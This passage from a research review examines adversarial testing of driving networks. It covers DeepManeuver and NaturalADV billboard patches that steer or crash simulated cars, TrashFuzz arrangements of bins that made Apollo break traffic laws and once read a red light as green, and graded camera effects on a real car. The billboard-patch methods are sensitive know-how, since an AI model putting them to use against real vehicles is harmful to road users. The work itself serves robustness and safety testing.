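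This affects the two kinds of disagreement differently. A picture that people can't recognise will nearly always look odd to them, so the 18 digits and 4 ImageNet pictures are fair examples of images that pass a detector but that people would notice. The 65 digits that only people accepted are much weaker evidence that a detector rejects images people would see as normal, because many had visible patches or grey backgrounds. If people had been asked whether those digits looked normal, they might have rejected them too, as DAIV did. DLFuzz's 59 digits are better examples, because the noise in them was slight.

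### Time and attention

A detector can process every pixel of every frame, while a driver can only glance at a billboard. Drivers would therefore miss things that a detector finds, even if they had the same experience as the network and judged images the same way.

Lack of time can stop someone from noticing an odd sign, but it rarely makes an ordinary sign seem odd, and it doesn't affect whether the image is inside the training distribution. A tester can measure its effect by showing the same scene to one group briefly and to another for as long as they like. If only the second group objects, the first lacked time. If neither group objects to an image far from the training data, as with local people and the advertisement near Kyoto, the cause is something other than lack of time. Choosing an engineer with recorded footage as the observer removes most of the divergence caused by lack of time.

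Attention can also make people better at detecting a small perturbation than a score averaged over the frame. A grid of bright squares draws the eye, so a person may look at it for the whole glance even if it covers a small patch and barely changes the score.

### The missing study of driving images

No published study appears to score the same driving images on both criteria. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) comes close. People compared pairs of driving images and said whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way, reaching a consensus on 87 of 108 pairs. An automatic check wrongly accepted 3% of the generated images and wrongly discarded 18% of the good ones. People also rated how realistic the images looked, but the automatic check assessed the layout of the road, not the distance from a network's training data.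 In *DILLEMA* (2025), which also generates altered driving images, people checked whether roads, vehicles and pedestrians had survived the changes. An image could pass this check while looking very strange.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), a later comparison of image generators, used 364 human participants instead of the detectors, on the grounds that detectors can't be used to check whether an image has kept its correct label.

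Ghobari and colleagues had both an autoencoder's error and human labels for the same images, but none of the images came from driving. Their classifier, which combines 13 measures, was on average 15.0% more accurate at predicting the human labels than a method that used only the autoencoder's error, even before they added repeated human checks. It was 4.6% more accurate than a method that used only visual information fidelity. At least on these images, reconstruction error was therefore a poorer guide to what people accepted than visual information fidelity.

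A tester could start with PAN, whose pictures already have human ratings, by training an autoencoder on ordinary CARLA frames and computing each picture's reconstruction error. The rank correlation between errors and ratings would give a first estimate of how far the two criteria agree on camouflaged cars. PAN's ratings mix naturalness with beauty, so a proper test would need new participants to say whether anything looks out of place.

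## Generating perturbations to meet each criterion, and the loss of strength

To generate natural perturbations, testers often take a method with no naturalness constraint, add one, and measure how much strength is lost. Von Stein's work on roadside billboards starts with a program called DeepManeuver.

### A billboard patch optimised for strength alone

DeepManeuver builds on DeepBillboard, an earlier program that records images as a car drives normally past a billboard, then searches for a patch that changes the steering on those images. Von Stein points out that once the patch starts to work, the car leaves the path where DeepBillboard recorded the images, and the patch may fail from the new positions.

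DeepManeuver avoids this by running a driving simulator during the search:

1. The simulated car drives one step with the current patch on the billboard, and the program stores the new camera image.
2. The program works out which steering value would bring the car closer to the manoeuvre the tester wants.
3. It adjusts the patch to produce that steering on the new image while keeping the steering on earlier images the same.
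4. It puts the adjusted patch on the billboard and returns to step 1, until the car crashes, leaves the road or passes the billboard.

Let f be the driving network, p the patch, xₜ the image at step t and ψₜ the steering at that step. At step n, the program looks for the patch that minimises

L₁(f(xₙ + p), target) + Σₜ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ L₂(f(xₜ + p), ψₜ)

L₁ and L₂ measure differences in steering. Without the sum, the adjusted patch might change the car's steering from the start, and the car would never reach the place where it took image xₙ.

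Von Stein tested both programs on a version of DAVE-2 in the BeamNG simulator. Each patch was a square grid of colours. The table gives the share of runs in which the car performed the intended manoeuvre, for four of the six scenarios:

| Scenario | DeepBillboard, 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | DeepManeuver, 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn on a straight road | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 30.4% | 21.0% |
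| Right turn on a straight road | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Left turn on a right-hand curve | 0.2% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 54.6% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Right turn on a right-hand curve | 47.2% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 81.6% |

Over all six scenarios, DeepManeuver's success rate was on average 20.7 percentage points higher than DeepBillboard's. Von Stein also tested an improved DeepBillboard that used noisy copies of the images and a second recorded drive, but still didn't use a simulator during the search. DeepManeuver beat this version by only 8.6 points, so more than half of its advantage came from changes that didn't need the simulator.

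DeepManeuver can also target a more specific path. In one test, the goal was to make the car cut a corner by passing within a metre of each of several points, and it did so in 68.4% of runs.

The objective does not account for the patch's appearance. Von Stein describes the resulting patches as unlike the billboards in the training data and unnatural to people, so they are poor candidates under either criterion.

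### Two proposed routes to a natural patch

In the 2024 proposal, von Stein planned a separate method for each naturalness criterion. To keep a patch within the training distribution, the program would place a decoder in front of the driving network during the search. The decoder would come from PreFixer, an earlier von Stein project that translates images from a new camera into images like those from the old one. PreFixer's training penalises changes in the driving network's steering as well as differences between pixels. This partly answers von Stein's objection that pixel error gives clouds and lane lines equal weight.

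Some evidence suggests that such a decoder preserves the information the driving network relies on. After training on 50,000 images, PreFixer let a simulated car cover an average of 87 to 93 metres of a 100-metre road under four kinds of camera change. In the proposed search, the decoder's learned dictionary would bias the patch towards features from the training images.

The tester would still have to repeat the test without the decoder. During the search, the network receives the decoder's version of the patched image, but when the patch is on a billboard, the network receives it without the decoder's changes. A patch that works during the search may do so only because the decoder turns it into something else. The patch itself could also look unfamiliar even though the decoder's copy looks ordinary.

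Von Stein's other route would start from a finished DeepManeuver patch that already causes many crashes and restyle it with an image-to-image diffusion model. Such a model adds random noise to a picture and then removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. With a little noise, the result keeps most of the original's layout and colours, and adding more noise lets the model change more. Von Stein restyled a 20×20 grid using a prompt that included "museum", "advertisement" and "modern art". The result looked more like a picture that might appear on a billboard, but the proposal gives no crash rate for it.

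The diffusion model has no information about which parts of the patch affect the steering. Von Stein therefore planned to vary the prompt and the amount of noise, and to keep versions that remained strong on a set of test images. The plan for judging naturalness was to use image metrics, a small assessment by the authors, and possibly a language model. The authors would know what an attack looks like, so their ratings would be little evidence of how many strangers would notice one.

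AdvDiffuser, an existing method that von Stein discusses, combines the two stages. It alternates between perturbing an image to fool a classifier and using a diffusion model to remove the unnatural parts of the perturbation. It mostly changes the image outside the main object, but someone who controls a billboard can change only the billboard.

The abstract of the finished dissertation, *Improving Robustness for ADS* (von Stein, 2025), lists PreFixer, DeepManeuver and a third method, NaturalADV. It mentions neither the decoder route nor the diffusion route. NaturalADV is simpler than either, moving a strong patch towards one harmless picture that the tester chooses.

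### NaturalADV

A 2025 workshop poster by von Stein, in *NaturalADV*, describes the method and gives results. The program needs a strong patch s, a benign picture b and a set of driving images x recorded without a patch. It then adjusts a patch p to reduce

w₁ · D(p, b) + w₂ · |f(x + p) − f(x + s)|

D measures how much the patch differs from the benign picture, and the other term measures how much the patch's effect on the steering differs from the strong patch's effect. The tester sets the weights w₁ and w₂. The poster's formula uses one symbol for both p and b, but this version separates them to match the poster's description and results. At each step, the program changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction would reduce the total.

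Von Stein measured resemblance with the structural similarity score (SSIM) and tested seven pairs of weights in a simulator. Deviation is the car's average distance from the centre of the road, and the last column shows deviation minus the 2.23 metres measured with the benign picture.

| Weight on similarity, steering | SSIM to benign picture | Crash rate | Deviation | Difference from benign picture |
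|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00, 1.00 | 0.24 | 53% | 2.75 m | +0.52 m |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 0.21 | 22% | 2.45 m | +0.22 m |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.33 | 18% | 2.37 m | +0.14 m |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.46 | 2% | 2.31 m | +0.08 m |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.51 | 0% | 2.21 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0% | 2.24 m | +0.01 m |
| 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 2.23 m | 0 |

With no weight on similarity, the patch crashed the car in 53% of runs. With equal weights, the crash rate was 2%, and the car drove only 8 centimetres farther from the centre than it did with the benign picture. This patch can still crash the car, as Von Stein notes, but it does so about 96% less often. The poster doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, two crashes would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

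The last row gives the baseline for the other deviations. Nearly all of the 2.31-metre deviation was also present with a harmless billboard, presumably because the car drives in a lane to one side of the road's centre.

The largest loss of strength came with no measured gain in similarity to the target. When the weight on similarity rose from 0 to 0.10, the crash rate fell from 53% to 22%, and SSIM also fell, from 0.24 to 0.21. Equal weights have no special meaning, because one term measures image similarity and the other measures steering. Rescaling the steering values would change which row of the table counted as "equal".

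SSIM to a chosen picture doesn't directly measure either naturalness criterion. The chosen picture might not resemble anything in the training data, and a patch halfway between it and the strong patch might look like a printing fault. The poster reports that the strong patch's colours remained visible even at a weight of 0.90, where SSIM was 0.70 and the crashes had already stopped. To test the criteria themselves, von Stein would have needed to score the patched frames with an out-of-distribution detector and ask people whether the billboards looked out of place.

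The dissertation's abstract sounds more optimistic than the poster. It reports that NaturalADV can preserve a benign picture's naturalness and still make the whole driving system fail, and that the choice of naturalness measure and optimisation method strongly affects the perturbations' strength. The abstract gives no crash rates, so the poster's table remains the clearest evidence of how large the trade-off is.

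### Whether a natural patch has to be weaker

There is a simple argument that naturalness can't be free. If A is the set of natural patches and B is the set of all patches, A lies inside B, and so

max strength over A ≤ max strength over B

The strongest natural patch can at best equal the strongest patch of any kind. But this limit applies to the best possible patches, and a search may not find them.

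A constraint that steers a search away from useless patterns can make its results stronger, as DeepManeuver's results illustrate. Any 5×5 pattern can also appear on a 15×15 grid, with each coloured square drawn as a 3×3 block, so the finer grid allows every pattern the coarser one does and many more. Yet in all four scenarios in the table, DeepManeuver succeeded less often with the 15×15 grid than with the 5×5 one. When the car was about 30 metres away, the billboard covered roughly 400 pixels, so each square of the finer grid covered fewer than two. The search may have optimised detail that the camera could barely record.

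A naturalness constraint is less likely to help in this way, because ordinary pictures need fine detail and a 5×5 grid can't show a recognisable advertisement. The available results show losses of strength, but of very different sizes. Toledo and colleagues found far fewer violations in their searches once a generator restricted the images, while the T-shirt patches in *BadPatch* gained only a little strength as their similarity score fell.

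NaturalADV may lose so much strength partly because it makes the billboard resemble one particular picture, when any of thousands of ordinary advertisements would do. A search over all of them would have a much better chance of finding one that also misleads the network. This is a reason to expect the diffusion route to lose less strength, but a driving test is needed to find out.

Part of the loss may also come from optimising on recorded images. Like DeepBillboard, NaturalADV uses images from a drive without the patch. All seven rows of the table share this disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why the crash rate falls as the weight on similarity rises, but a stronger search might have caused more crashes at every weight. Von Stein suggests running NaturalADV inside DeepManeuver's loop.

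### Ordinary objects in permitted places

Another way to make a test natural is to change only where objects stand, not how they look. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced TrashFuzz, a program that arranges bins, benches, trees, hydrants and rubbish bags along a simulated road. They presented the work at ICST, a software-testing conference, in May 2026.

The researchers enforce realism with 12 placement rules taken from Singapore's code of practice for work on public streets, the country's guidelines on trees, and advice from three waste companies. For example, a tree must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and a bin may not block the road or the footpath. The program discards any arrangement that breaks a rule. When the researchers placed objects at random, 56% of arrangements with one object obeyed every rule, but only 1.6% of those with seven did.

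TrashFuzz describes each object by its type, its angle and its position relative to the car's starting point. It needs no access to the inside of the driving system:

1. It runs a random permitted arrangement in the simulator and calculates how close the car came to breaking each traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reaches 90, the margin is 10. A margin of zero or less is a violation.
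2. It alters one object at a time and runs each new arrangement.
3. It divides the change in margin by the size of the alteration, to estimate how much that object matters.
4. It uses the alteration with the largest effect to build the next arrangement, and repeats the process.

The main TrashFuzz tests used version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo combines cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, so it is larger than the image-based driving models in the other tests. TrashFuzz caused Apollo to break 15 of 24 testable Chinese traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed. Apollo sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move, or mistook two neighbouring bins for a vehicle. In the most dangerous case, a group of bins overloaded its traffic-light recognition, and Apollo treated a red light as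 green.

Apollo also broke laws with no added objects. Sun and colleagues split the 24 laws into 82 specific ways of breaking them and counted how many occurred. The average was 7 with no objects, 13.25 with one and 19.75 with seven, so adding objects increased violations, but a tester shouldn't attribute every violation to them. The figure of 15 laws has no matching figure for runs without added objects.

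A genetic algorithm from an earlier program, LawBreaker, averaged 18.25 with seven objects under the same rules, so much of the effect seems to come from the objects rather than TrashFuzz's search. Sun and colleagues didn't run TrashFuzz without the placement rules, so we can't tell from their results how much the rules weaken the perturbations. They also placed objects in front of a second driving system, Autoware, which sometimes misidentified a mailbox or a pine tree as a pedestrian, but they checked only its perception and didn't run a full search for violations.

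Sun and colleagues describe their scenarios as appearing natural to people, but they check this only with placement rules. A row of seven bins might follow the rules and still look strange. None of the rules concerns Apollo's training data. The method enforces one kind of realism, which is what a safety tester needs. It probably also does well on noticeability, since few people would suspect a bin standing where bins are allowed, but only a study with human observers could confirm that.

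### Graded camera and weather effects in simulation

Testers can also apply a fixed effect, such as fog or blur, and increase it in steps, without tailoring it to fool a particular network. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 such effects from earlier research and kept 32. Their software, PerturbationDrive, applies each effect at five levels while a simulated car drives.

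They trained DAVE-2 to control both steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and tested it on ten roads. Without any effect, the car finished every road in both simulators. The table gives the share of roads it finished with some of the effects, averaged over the five levels:

| Effect | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
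| Zigzag lines drawn over the image | 100% | 100% |
| Image shifted to one side | 20% | 64% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 24% | 82% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |

Unnatural effects weren't always the strongest. In Udacity, snow and fog caused far more failures than noise or zigzag lines, which a camera wouldn't record in that form. However, the levels of different effects aren't directly comparable. The results also depended heavily on the simulator. Snow was nearly harmless in Donkey Car, even though both networks had the same design.

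Lambertenghi and colleagues judged the images themselves, without outside raters, and did not compare them with the training images. They rejected effects that changed the scene too much, such as turning it upside down. To set the top level, they increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. This procedure tests whether an image is valid. At the top level, the scene is barely intelligible, so anyone looking at the image would notice the effect. The researchers acknowledge that many of the effects are not naturalistic.

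They then retrained the network on perturbed images and tested it in Udacity's own simulated weather, which adds effects such as falling raindrops to the scene. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 42% to 78% in rain. Retraining also gave the network practice on new roads, which may explain part of the improvement, since its success rate in clear weather rose too, from 64% to 78%. The retraining images also included simple versions of fog and snow, so these results don't clearly contradict Zhao and colleagues' view that unnatural failures reveal little about ordinary variation.

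### The same effects on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026), from the PerturbationDrive researchers' group, reports tests of 41 camera effects and 31 LiDAR effects on a full-sized car, a Volkswagen Passat. The tests took place on a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. The camera tests used a steering network modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives. While the car drove at 20 km/h, an onboard computer altered each camera image before the network received it.

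The researchers kept PerturbationDrive's five levels for the camera effects, starting with the strongest and trying weaker ones only if the car failed. Five effects, including fog and rain, took longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each image, so the researchers left them out of the driving tests. Fifteen of the other 36 caused a failure at one or more levels. At every level except the lowest, snowflakes made the steering so erratic that the car couldn't start properly. Strong sun glare made the car turn too little in the bends, and swapped colours led to a collision.

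Lambertenghi and colleagues also ran each effect on recorded images and measured the average squared change in steering. The results were a poor guide to the driving tests:

| Effect | Average squared steering change on recorded images | Result on the road at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic start |
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | Completed |
| Edges drawn over the image | 0.65 | Completed |
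| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too sharply |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision near the end |

These results agree with the earlier evidence that a small error on stored images can grow when the car is moving. They are less certain for any single effect, because the researchers made 119 drives with camera and LiDAR effects, about one for each level they tested. The collision under the high-pass filter, which came after 96% of the route, could have been partly bad luck.

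The levels came from PerturbationDrive, so they had the same weakness as a measure of naturalness. The driving tests included neither out-of-distribution scores for the altered images nor human judgments of whether they looked natural. All the training drives took place on the same street, so many effects probably produced images far from the training data, but the steering error doesn't measure that distance.

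Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network on perturbed images. They then compared the old and new versions in real conditions, with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud, using three drives in each condition. They report that retraining made the network more robust to such conditions without making it worse in normal ones.

### Regenerating the whole scene

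Diffusion models can also redraw an entire driving image, for example by turning a dry road into a wet one. This is more useful for safety testing than for security testing, because an attacker can't change the appearance of a whole street. Wang, Song and colleagues used vision-language models to evaluate regenerated scenes and found that the scenes can be fairly convincing.

Like Zhao and colleagues' generator, the model may also change the correct answer, for example by moving the edge of the road. PerturbationDrive leaves out generative effects because style transfer distorted textures and colours, and the other kind of model considered works only on images like those it was trained on.

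Speed is also a problem for closed-loop tests. A simple fog filter was already too slow for the Volkswagen, and a diffusion model that needs many steps to generate each image would probably be slower. In a simulator, the tester can pause the simulation until the next image is ready.
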